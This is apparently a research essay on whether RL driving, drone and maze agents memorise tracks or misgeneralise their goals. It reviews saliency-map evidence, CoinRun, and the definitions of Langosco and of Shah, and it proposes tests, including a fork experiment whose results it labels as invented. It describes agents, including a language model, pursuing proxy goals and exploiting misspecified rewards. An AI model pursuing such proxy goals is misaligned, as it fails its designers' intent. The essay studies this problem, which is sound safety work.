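The choice of training track could distort the single-track results, because in *Formula RL* it determined whether agents could finish unseen tracks. Each of the five single-track agents should train on a different track, and every start rule should use the same five tracks. Scoring all the agents on their training tracks as well would test the rally paper's other claim, that starting at the beginning of a track improves performance on the training tracks.

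## Memorised scenery and memorised trajectories

An agent trained on a single track passes the same grandstand before the same hairpin thousands of times. Once it is skilled, it also arrives there on nearly the same line every lap. It can come to rely on either the grandstand or its usual line to predict the hairpin. The grandstand comes before the hairpin however the agent drives, so that cue fails only when the scenery changes. The usual line predicts the hairpin only while the agent keeps to that line, which makes the link between them a case of policy confounding.

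Suau also lists Song and colleagues' Sonic experiments among reports of policy confounding. The on-screen timer fits that description because it is a reliable guide only while the agent keeps its usual pace.

### What the Gran Turismo agent responds to

Vasco and colleagues trained separate agents for Monza, Spa and the Tokyo Expressway, and compared each with more than 130,000 human players. Over 500 laps per track, the agents beat the fastest human time in 94.0 per cent of laps at Monza, 99.8 per cent in Tokyo and every lap at Spa. Vasco and colleagues did not test the agents on an unseen track, so any evidence of memorisation has to come from the tracks used in training.

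If the agents memorised their tracks, what they memorised must depend on the camera image, because replaying a fixed list of commands cannot explain these times. An agent trained without the image could not drive at all, and tiny numerical differences in the game's physics make the car's path vary from lap to lap.

To find out which parts of the image mattered, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. They adapted a method called Guided Grad-CAM. The last image-processing layer of their network divides the picture into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and measures 512 features in each. The map combines those features with the effect of single pixels:

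$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big) \times \max\Big(\frac{\partial a}{\partial o},\, 0\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial a}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $a$ is the steering command, $o$ is the image and $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in cell $(i,j)$. The weight $w_k$ is large if strengthening the feature would change the steering a lot, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The left-hand factor is a coarse map of 16 cells, and the right-hand factor adds detail. Steering commands are positive in one direction and negative in the other, so the formula keeps only the pixels that push the steering one way.

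Besides tree lines and kerbs, the maps highlighted the car's rear-view mirror, which shows only the road already driven. Vasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent used the fixed layout to work out where it was. A less striking explanation is that the agent used the road edges in the mirror to tell which way the car was pointing.

New agents trained at Monza with the mirror blacked out still consistently beat the fastest human, so an agent can learn to drive equally well without it. This does not show that the original agent ignored the mirror, because the new agents had all of training to find other cues. Covering the original agent's mirror while it drives would test this directly.

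### How far to trust a saliency map

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests of whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on data with scrambled labels. If a map hardly changes under either test, it cannot explain the original network's behaviour. Guided Grad-CAM failed, as did guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. Plain gradients and standard Grad-CAM passed.

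This matters for the racing maps because each cell of the coarse grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, so the fine detail determines whether a map picks out the tree line or the hill behind it. However, Vasco and colleagues describe removing negative values only from the final gradient, while standard guided backpropagation removes them at every layer. Their version may therefore behave more like plain gradients.

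The tests are also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight-randomisation test depends on the images and the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the test.

Vasco and colleagues have more direct evidence that the pixels their maps highlight matter to the agents. They blacked out those pixels, at most 5 per cent of the image, while the agents drove at Monza, and the agents got much less far round the track. With pixels blacked out at random, the agents still completed laps consistently with 10 per cent missing, though never with 20 per cent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference if the highlighted pixels lie close together, because a solid patch can hide a kerb that scattered dots leave visible.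 Blacking out patches of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image would be a fairer control.

Knowing that the pixels matter does not show what the agent uses them for. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A gap in the wall showed up brightly on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. But when they moved the brick pattern sideways, the gap's brightness on the map changed, although the gap itself was the same.

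In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. When researchers froze the score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. A tester therefore cannot use a saliency map to predict how badly an agent will drive when a landmark disappears.

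Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, then stating each as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, if the agent uses the tree line to find its braking point, moving the trees should move the braking point. They also prefer changing the game to changing the pixels. Blacking out part of the image creates a picture the simulator would never draw, so the agent may crash only because the picture is strange. Moving the trees in the simulator still gives the agent an ordinary picture.

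### A different time of day

Vasco and colleagues also raced their Monza agents at times of day other than the one used in training, and the agents could no longer complete laps. The track and the car were the same, so the change in appearance must have caused the failure.

This is strong evidence that the agents would struggle on an unseen track that looked different, but it does not prove that they had memorised scenery. A new time of day changes the look of the tarmac, kerbs and grass as well as the clouds, so an agent that steered only by the road edge would also fail if it could no longer make out the edge. A tester could separate these explanations by changing only the sky and distant scenery in one test and only the light on the road in another. If the agent fails only when the sky and distant scenery change, it was relying on them.

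Designers have tried to make agents depend less on such details. Lee and colleagues worried that their agent would rely too heavily on static features such as the track layout, so they reset its networks partway through training and randomly shifted the training images by up to 4 of their 64 pixels. Both measures made its race results better or more consistent, but these results came from the track where it had trained. A shifted image still shows the same grandstand beside the same bend, so shifting gives the agent little reason to ignore landmarks.

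Mares and colleagues went further and removed colours and textures from some agents' input, because they considered overfitting to the look of the training track a significant weakness of learning directly from pixels. These agents received outlines of the objects in the image, in one version with optical flow, which shows how each part of the picture is moving. They got slightly further round Thruxton than agents given ordinary images, but drove more slowly. The team did not test them on a new track, and outlines would still show the shape of a grandstand or a row of trees.

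### An extra gate for a racing drone

The most direct tests for memorised trajectories come from racing drones. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* trained policies on single courses marked out by gates, then examined why they failed elsewhere. On 40 unseen courses, these policies had a success rate of 0.0 per cent, while a generalist policy trained on many courses usually succeeded.

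The single-track policies received the drone's orientation, its speeds, its previous command and the exact positions of the next two gates, but no camera images. They had no scenery to memorise, so their failures can only be evidence about memorised trajectories.

In one test, researchers added a gate to a course called Figure8, exactly on the path that a policy trained on the course already flew. The drone did not have to change its path, but after passing through the extra gate it became unstable and crashed. The researchers concluded that the policy had in effect memorised a single trajectory.

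The crash shows that the policy depended on the usual arrangement of gates, but the policy may not have memorised a sequence of moves. The extra gate made the next gate suddenly much closer than usual, which gave the policy an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Any policy trained on a narrow range of inputs might fail there. Placing the extra gate at a distance and angle that already occur elsewhere on the course would help to distinguish these explanations.

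In another test, a policy trained on the BigS course flew a different course, Kidney. It turned right at the first gate, as BigS requires, and crashed because Kidney turns left there. Its inputs included the position of the following gate, which was enough information to turn correctly. But the first turn on BigS always goes right, so the policy could succeed there without using that information. Whether such a turn shows a wrong goal or only a lack of skill is a separate question.

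The third piece of evidence comes from the critics. At the first gate of the SplitS course, the researchers plotted each critic's value estimate for different positions of the drone while keeping the rest of the input fixed. The single-track critic gave high values only to one narrow corridor, while the generalist's critic gave them to a much broader area leading through the gate.

The corridor is consistent with a policy that can fly only one path, but it may also appear because the critic had too little data outside the corridor to make good estimates. Because the critic does not fly the drone, the plot cannot show what caused a particular crash.

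Together, the three results are good evidence that these policies had specialised in one path through each course. But each is a single example, so they do not show how often such a policy would handle an extra gate or turn the right way.

### Whether a visible road edge helps

Unlike a drone, a car usually has a visible road edge on either side. An agent that responds to the edge can correct small errors even on a road it has never seen. This is a reason to expect driving agents to depend less on one trajectory than drone agents do, and experiments with small racing cars partly support it.

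*TC-Driver* (Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated car that could not see the road ahead. Its inputs were its progress along the track, its distance from a reference path, its heading and its speeds. On a single track, the agent can use progress in place of sight, for example by learning to brake at 120 m and turn at 150 m. On another track, those distances correspond to different places.

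This agent crashed in 24 of 63 laps (38 per cent) on three unseen tracks. Another agent, which also received the next stretch of a planned path, crashed in 8 of 63. All eight crashes happened on one track, where the agent with the path did worse than the one without it. The two agents also had slightly different rewards, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

Surprisingly, the agent without a view of the road completed 62 per cent of its laps. Presumably it used its distance from the path and its heading to determine when to steer back, even where its memorised positions were useless. A camera-driven car can use a visible road edge to make the same kind of correction.

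Lap times on the training track do not show which information an agent uses. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compared a policy that received the shape of the track ahead with one that received only its progress along the track. The first was only slightly faster, although the second had to memorise the layout.

Cars that can sense the track walls have transferred well from a single training track. Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2021) trained model cars with LiDAR in *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing*. Dreamer agents trained only on a track called Austria completed at least one lap of every other track in simulation. A Dreamer agent also drove one lap in each direction on a real track where it had not trained, and it finished a lap with two obstacles placed beyond the hardest bend.

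The car still finished when obstacles forced it to change its path, while the drone crashed when an extra gate was added, even though it could have kept the same path. This was a single demonstration, and the cars and drones also differed in their algorithms and speeds.

Some agents in that study transferred poorly. Dreamer agents trained on a track where most bends turn the same way did poorly on Austria, probably because they had too little practice at turning the other way. The best agent that learned without a predictive model could drive only the simplest new track. But such agents had not managed a full lap of the harder training tracks either, so their failure on new tracks is not evidence of memorisation.

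A more recent car transferred with an even simpler design. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) trained a small network without memory on depth measurements in one environment. It then drove unseen tracks without a collision. Its path differed from a calculated ideal line by an average of 0.08 per cent in the training environment and 14.60 per cent on unseen tracks. The agent had evidently fitted its line closely to the training track, but it could still drive others.

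These results show that a car trained on one track is not always limited to one trajectory. They provide little evidence about memorised scenery, because LiDAR and depth sensors record shapes without colours, shadows or clouds. The closest evidence from cameras comes from the Donkey cars in *Learning to Drive*, which transferred well from one small track but drove slowly.

Speed matters because the road edge helps more with steering than with braking. At 0.5 metres per second, a Donkey car can wait until it reaches a bend before reacting. A racing car has to brake while the bend is still a few pixels wide or hidden, when a familiar tree or grandstand may be the clearest cue. So if a fast camera-driven agent has memorised its track, this is most likely to show in where it brakes.

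### Tests for a camera-driven car

Suppose a car normally brakes 90 m before a hairpin, 10 m after passing a grandstand. A tester moves the grandstand 30 m further from the hairpin and leaves the road unchanged. An agent that judges the bend by the road still brakes at 90 m. One that uses the grandstand as its mark brakes at about 120 m, and one that combines both cues brakes somewhere in between.

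A braking point that moves by the same distance as the grandstand is better evidence than a crash that the agent uses the grandstand to decide when to brake. An unfamiliar image might disrupt the agent's driving in many ways, but it is unlikely to move the braking point by exactly that distance. The tester should repeat the run with the grandstand moved by several different distances and check whether the braking point moves with it each time.

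Other changes to the training track test for different kinds of memorisation:

| Change | If the car drives normally | If the car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cover one object in the image | The agent can manage without the object while other cues remain | The agent needed the object, or the covered patch itself upset it |
| Add 50 m of straight before a bend | The agent does not depend on the distance or time since the last corner | Braking 50 m too early suggests a memorised sequence; braking too late may only mean that the car arrived faster |
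| Start the car on the other side of the road | The agent can drive the bend from an unusual line | The agent depends on its usual line, or has not learned to recover |
| Mirror the track and its scenery | The agent has not simply memorised the order of left and right turns | The agent memorised that order, or has had too little practice at turning one way |

Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to agents with a recurrent memory, because the memory can carry information from one change to the next. Clearing the memory and driving a normal run-up before each test would reduce this problem.

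The tester should also test a second agent, ideally one trained on many tracks, with the same changes. If both agents brake late after the tester lengthens the straight, the higher approach speed has probably made the bend harder. If only the single-track agent brakes late, memorisation becomes a more likely explanation.

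## Deciding whether a failure is goal misgeneralisation

The drone trained on BigS turned right on a course that went left, and crashed. It may have lost its skill in the unfamiliar setting, or it may have skilfully flown the wrong course. Either could explain the crash, so to decide between them, a tester needs a definition of goal misgeneralisation that they can apply to a recorded run.

### Two definitions

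According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which describes any system in two ways, as a "device" or as an "agent". A device follows a rule that turns inputs directly into actions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent, in this narrower sense, acts to achieve something, such as reaching a blue balloon.

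The observer records a trajectory $\tau$, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in a run, and works out how probable it is under each description:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ runs over the possible goals and $d$ over the possible rules. The weight $\eta$ is the probability the observer gave each goal or rule before seeing the run. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The observer can then rank the possible goals by $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

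Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a 20-by-20 grid world. In the table, a smaller number means the description explains the run better.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
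| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The definition classified all four correctly, but the researchers had scripted the behaviours to be clear examples. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose. Nobody could run it over every possible goal of a camera-driven car, though a small version works for a single choice between two roads.

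Shah and colleagues call an agent capable of a task if a little extra training would make it do the task well. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already achieves that goal well without extra training. Goal misgeneralisation requires that, in the new setting, the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. Suppose a car turns neatly into the pit lane on every lap, but could not have driven the next hairpin on the main circuit even with a little extra training. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation because the car drives capably to the wrong place. Shah and colleagues' definition counts it as a capability failure because the car could not have done what its designers wanted.

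### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues put it at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. The agent played from pixels and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising a few layouts.

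For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the character could reach. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin, not for reaching the end.

A character running to the right will hit some coins by accident. To estimate how often, the researchers calculated how many coins an agent would collect if it could not see them. The trained agent collected more than that, so the coin had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. The coin had almost no influence on their agents, which earned nearly the same reward whether or not it was visible.

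When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and higher percentages reduced this failure further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of each training level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere in a level.

The original behaviour fits at least two wrong goals, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time, as "move right" predicts. The critic had learned something else, as its estimate was highest just before the wall and the coin made no discernible difference to it. A tester who infers a car's goal from its critic could therefore be wrong.

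### Mazes, keys and other examples

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, because training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and found that changing the random seed could switch the preference from colour to shape.

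The proxy goal does not have to match the intended goal perfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

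Goal misgeneralisation can also be a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world with monsters, where shields gave protection but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of them. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between pursuing apples and pursuing shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had practised without monsters during training and did not have this problem.

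An agent can create the new situation itself. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared the forest and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

Goal misgeneralisation can also appear without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked the user for two unknown values before calculating an answer. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

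Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so these examples are evidence that it can happen, but not of how often a tester should expect it.

### Four questions about a failed run

The definitions suggest four questions, which a tester can ask in order.

1. **Was the reward correct?** The loophole test of Knox and colleagues applies here. If the failed run earns at least as much training reward as the intended behaviour would have, the fault lies in the reward.
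2. **Is the agent still competent?** What matters here is how the car drives, not where it goes. A competent car holds a steady line, slows down for bends and corrects small errors. If it does none of this, the failure is one of capability. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the tester also has to check that the car could have driven the intended route.
3. **Does one alternative goal predict the behaviour?** The tester writes down the goal and compares it with other explanations. It has to be a goal that the car could fail to achieve. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it walks. Nobody could tell from its path whether it was trying to get there.
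4. **Does the prediction hold on further tracks?** It is easy to invent a goal that fits one run. The tester should predict what the car will do on several new tracks before it drives them, as the permeable wall did for "move right" in CoinRun.

If the car is competent but no goal passes the last two questions, the tester should leave the failure unclassified.

### Applying the questions to driving failures

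The table applies the questions to five failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Reward correct? | Still competent? | Alternative goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding along a rail under $v\cos\alpha$ | No | Yes | Not needed | Reward misspecification |
| Keeping to the middle under $v(\cos\alpha - d)$ | Not if the designers wanted a racing line | Yes | Not needed | Reward misspecification, or no failure at all |
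| Braking too late for a visible bend | Yes, if crashing costs enough | No | None that fits | Capability failure |
| Failing to complete laps in new lighting | Yes | Apparently not | None reported | Probably capability failure |
| The drone's wrong turn | Yes | Open to argument | "Fly the BigS course" | Probably capability failure |

**Wall contact** can be harder to classify when the training tracks have no walls. Suppose an agent trains with the reward $v\cos\alpha$ on tracks bordered by deep gravel, which slows the car so much that leaving the road always lowers the agent's return. The agent learns to drive cleanly, but on an unseen track with guard rails it starts sliding along them. The reward is at fault, because sliding along a rail scores well under it. The failure looks like goal misgeneralisation because the agent drove well in training, where the gravel hid the fault.

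Even if the reward does not penalise leaving the middle of the road, an agent may learn to stay there because its training roads left little room to move sideways. If it then keeps to the middle of a wide unseen track, driving smoothly but slowly, "stay in the middle" is a possible proxy goal. The tester could put an obstacle in the middle of the road and see whether the car returns there after passing it.

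Late braking can be predictable without being goal-directed, as with the car whose braking point moves with the grandstand. The rule "brake after the grandstand" passes the last two questions, but the car does nothing skilful to follow it, and that one line describes its braking completely. When the car then slides off at the bend, it is not performing any other task well, so this is a capability failure.

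**New lighting** is similar to a change in image contrast in CoinRun, which Langosco and colleagues used as their example of a capability failure when presenting their work. The Gran Turismo agents' failure at new times of day is probably also a capability failure. However, Vasco and colleagues report only that the agents could no longer complete laps, so another explanation is possible. If recordings showed a car smoothly following the edge of a long shadow off the course, and doing so again wherever the tester placed a shadow, goal misgeneralisation would be the better description.

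### Two readings of the drone's wrong turn

The reward in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* was correctly specified. It gave the drone points for getting closer to the next gate and for passing through it, and subtracted 4 points for a crash, so turning right when the next gate was on the left scored badly.

One can read the turn as goal misgeneralisation. The drone made the turn that BigS requires, much as the mouse went to the corner where the cheese used to be. The drone had learned to turn at speed, and its inputs included the position of the following gate, so it may have had the skill and the information to go left. This turn is what we would expect if the drone had learned the goal of flying the BigS course.

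The drone may instead have been repeating a memorised manoeuvre. The simple rule "turn right at the first gate" explains the turn equally well. The drone also crashed, and single-track policies like the one it used almost never completed an unseen course, so there is little evidence that it was still competent.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent can misgeneralise its goal only if its training was varied enough to teach it robust skills. Without that variety, agents tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. A single course provides little variety, so capability failure is the more likely explanation, although one wrong turn is not enough to confirm it.

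A tester could look for better evidence by starting the drone from several positions in front of the first gate, all within the range used in training. If the drone is aiming for where the next gate of BigS would be, it should adjust its path each time and arrive near the same spot. A fixed manoeuvre would take it to a different spot from each start.

### The same gap in the training data

Both kinds of failure can begin with training data that cannot tell two policies apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal version of this for goals. A training level $\theta$ cannot distinguish a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ from the true goal $R$ if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

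$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the level under goal $R$. On a circuit without a pit lane, for example, the best way to follow the left-hand edge might also be the best way to follow the circuit, so training there would not favour one goal over the other.

Memorised driving relies on the same kind of gap, but it differs from goal misgeneralisation in whether the agent can still drive competently on a new track. A car that replays memorised commands loses control at the first unfamiliar bend, while one that follows the left-hand edge still drives well but goes to the wrong place.

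Including a few training tracks that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one may not be enough to stop the agent learning the wrong one. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and 1 per cent of the training tracks have a pit lane. A policy that scores 0 on those tracks but drives perfectly on the rest still averages 0.99. If training stops at about that level, the agent can keep the wrong goal even though it lowered the return on some training tracks.

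Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in three maze games by changing the share of levels that distinguished the two goals. With levels drawn at random, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in one game, but the other two needed about 10 per cent. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had already made a large difference. The share needed evidently depends on the task, and none of these results shows what it would be for driving.

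### A driving test with forks

The following experiment is hypothetical and its results are invented. It adapts CoinRun to a camera-driven car.

The agent trains on 1,000 generated tracks with varied bends and several forks each. Before every fork, an arrow board shows which branch belongs to the course. A yellow line painted along the road always follows the same branch. The simulator uses the map to reward progress along the course and penalise leaving it. The agent can see both the arrow and the line, and following either one earns full reward.

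On the unseen test tracks, the line follows the wrong branch at every fork. It goes left at half of the forks. The two branches are mirror images of each other, so neither is easier to drive. Each branch continues for 500 m and includes several bends. The tester lets the run continue after a wrong turn to see how well the car drives on the wrong road.

The tester records one of four outcomes at each fork:

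- **Follows the course:** the car takes the branch shown by the arrow and completes the 500 m.
- **Follows the line competently:** the car takes the other branch and completes the 500 m without contact, slowing properly for the bends.
- **Leaves the road:** the car runs off or hits something on either branch.
- **Stops:** the car stands still for five seconds.

Suppose five agents, trained in different ways, each face 100 of these forks:

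| Agent | Follows the course | Follows the line competently | Leaves the road | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 88 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 17 | 56 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 5 | 78 |
| E | 47 | 45 | 5 | 3 |

Agent A has learned the intended goal, at least well enough for these forks.

Agent B is the candidate for goal misgeneralisation. It completed one branch or the other 94 times, and 88 of those times it was on the line's branch. A small version of Langosco and colleagues' calculation compares the goal "follow the line" with choosing at random. If the agent pursues the goal but makes mistakes at an unknown rate $\varepsilon$, and every rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of its choices is

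$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{88}\,\varepsilon^{6}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{95\binom{94}{6}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-11}$$

Random selection would produce the same choices with probability $0.5^{94} \approx 5 \times 10^{-29}$. The choices are therefore about $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ times more probable if the agent is pursuing the goal than if it is choosing at random.

Agent C leaves the road at more than half of the forks. The tester should check how it drives at forks where the line and the arrow agree. If it stays on the road there, the conflict between the two signs has disrupted its driving, and this is a capability failure. If it leaves the road there too, it cannot handle forks on unseen tracks at all.

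Agent D usually stops, which is harder to interpret. It may be unable to cope with the unfamiliar image, or it may have learned that standing still avoids penalties, as some of Fuchs and colleagues' agents did. Scoring the runs helps to rule out a faulty reward. If following the course would have earned more, stopping was a mistake under the training reward. But stopping is no evidence that the agent is skilfully pursuing another goal, so the tester should not call this goal misgeneralisation. Stopping might be the safest response to contradictory signs, although the training reward did not encourage it.

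Agent E drives well but divides its choices almost equally. By the same calculation, random choice explains them about 7.6 times better than "follow the line" does. Something else may still predict its choices, such as how large the arrow board appears in the image. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for such mixed results by offering agents two objects and measuring how often they prefer each.

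### Checking agent B

The calculation for agent B rules out random choice, but a simple reflex such as "keep the yellow paint in the centre of the image" would produce the same choices. In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, a system that moved along walls counted as a device because a short rule explained its path far better than any goal on their list. The list contained only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and the result might have been closer if it had included "stay beside a wall". The verdict on a line-following car would similarly depend on which goals and rules the tester chose to compare.

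The tester can separate a reflex from a goal by making the line harder to follow. A parked van could block it, or the paint could disappear for 40 m and resume round a bend. A simple reflex would steer the car into the van or leave it without guidance in the gap. If the car drives round the van and finds the line again on several new tracks, "follow the line" describes its behaviour better than a reflex does. Shah and colleagues' definition is less demanding, because it only requires the car to follow the line well, by any mechanism.

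Their definition requires the agent to be capable of following the course, so the tester should also remove the line from some forks. Suppose agent B then takes the branch shown by the arrow 90 times out of 100. It can evidently follow the arrow, but it follows the line when both are present, which is goal misgeneralisation under both definitions.

If agent B gets only 52 out of 100 right, it may never have learned to read the arrow. Its failure is still goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the car drives skilfully along the wrong road. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the tester would have to train the agent a little more at forks without a line. If it learns to use the arrow much faster than an untrained agent, it counts as capable.

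The tester should repeat the whole experiment with several agents that differ only in their training seed, and report each agent's results separately. Changing the seed changed which object was preferred in the colour-and-shape maze, so it could also affect whether a driving agent prefers the arrow or the line. If three of five agents followed the line and two followed the course, an average would hide the difference.

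### Whether the word "goal" adds anything

A sceptic could say, without mentioning a goal, that agent B learned to use the wrong feature, the paint instead of the arrow. Some of Shah and colleagues' own examples support this objection. One is an image classifier that labelled a photograph "wolf" whenever it contained snow, which they say can be interpreted as having a misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. If every misleading correlation counts as a goal, calling a failure goal misgeneralisation only means that the system learned the wrong feature.

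Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that an observer can describe a goal in more or less detail. Agent B might be following the line, following yellow lines only, or following lines only where the road is wide enough. All three descriptions fit the results at the forks. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues' test has a similar limit. The test rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system has goals, only about how well describing it as having goals fits.

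But a description that depends on the observer can still yield right or wrong predictions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases its measure on this, scoring a policy by how accurately the pursuit of a given goal predicts its actions. The three descriptions of agent B also yield different predictions, so a tester can distinguish between them by running the agent on a track with a white line or a narrower road.

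Suppose the painted line leads down an unfamiliar side road with a hairpin. If agent B's goal is to follow the line, we can predict that it will brake for the hairpin, steer round obstacles and return to the line afterwards. We couldn't predict this if we knew only that it uses the paint as a feature, because it might slow down, miss the bend or become confused. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a related distinction between a shortcut policy, which is a way of acting that happened to work in training, and a shortcut reward function. An agent with a shortcut reward function can find new actions that serve the same wrong aim. The snow classifier only outputs a label, so describing it as having a goal adds little to saying which feature it uses.

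The distinction also affects which harms a tester should look for. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an incapable agent can only cause accidents. The contrast is weaker for cars, because an accident at racing speed can be as bad as anything a skilful driver might do. Still, the two failures put different people at risk, since a car that loses control is most dangerous near the bend it misjudged, while one that follows a painted line could drive at full speed into a service road where nobody expects it.

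## What decides which goal an agent learns

In the hypothetical test with forks, agent A followed the arrow and agent B followed the yellow line. Either cue would have earned full reward in training, so something other than the reward must have decided which goal each agent learned. Experiments with maze agents point to the random seed, the prominence of each cue, earlier training, and how often the training levels separate the two goals. None of this evidence comes from driving, so for a car these factors are hypotheses that still need testing.

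### A hundred agents that differ only in their seed

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this comparison was flawed because the agent could not always see the line. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In large mazes, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

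The researchers therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, where both objects stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then moved through 1,000 new mazes containing two objects. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random moves, so a low step count indicated that an agent was still competent.

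Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and were just as competent. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. A tester who had trained only one agent could have concluded that such agents choose by shape or by colour, depending on the random seed.

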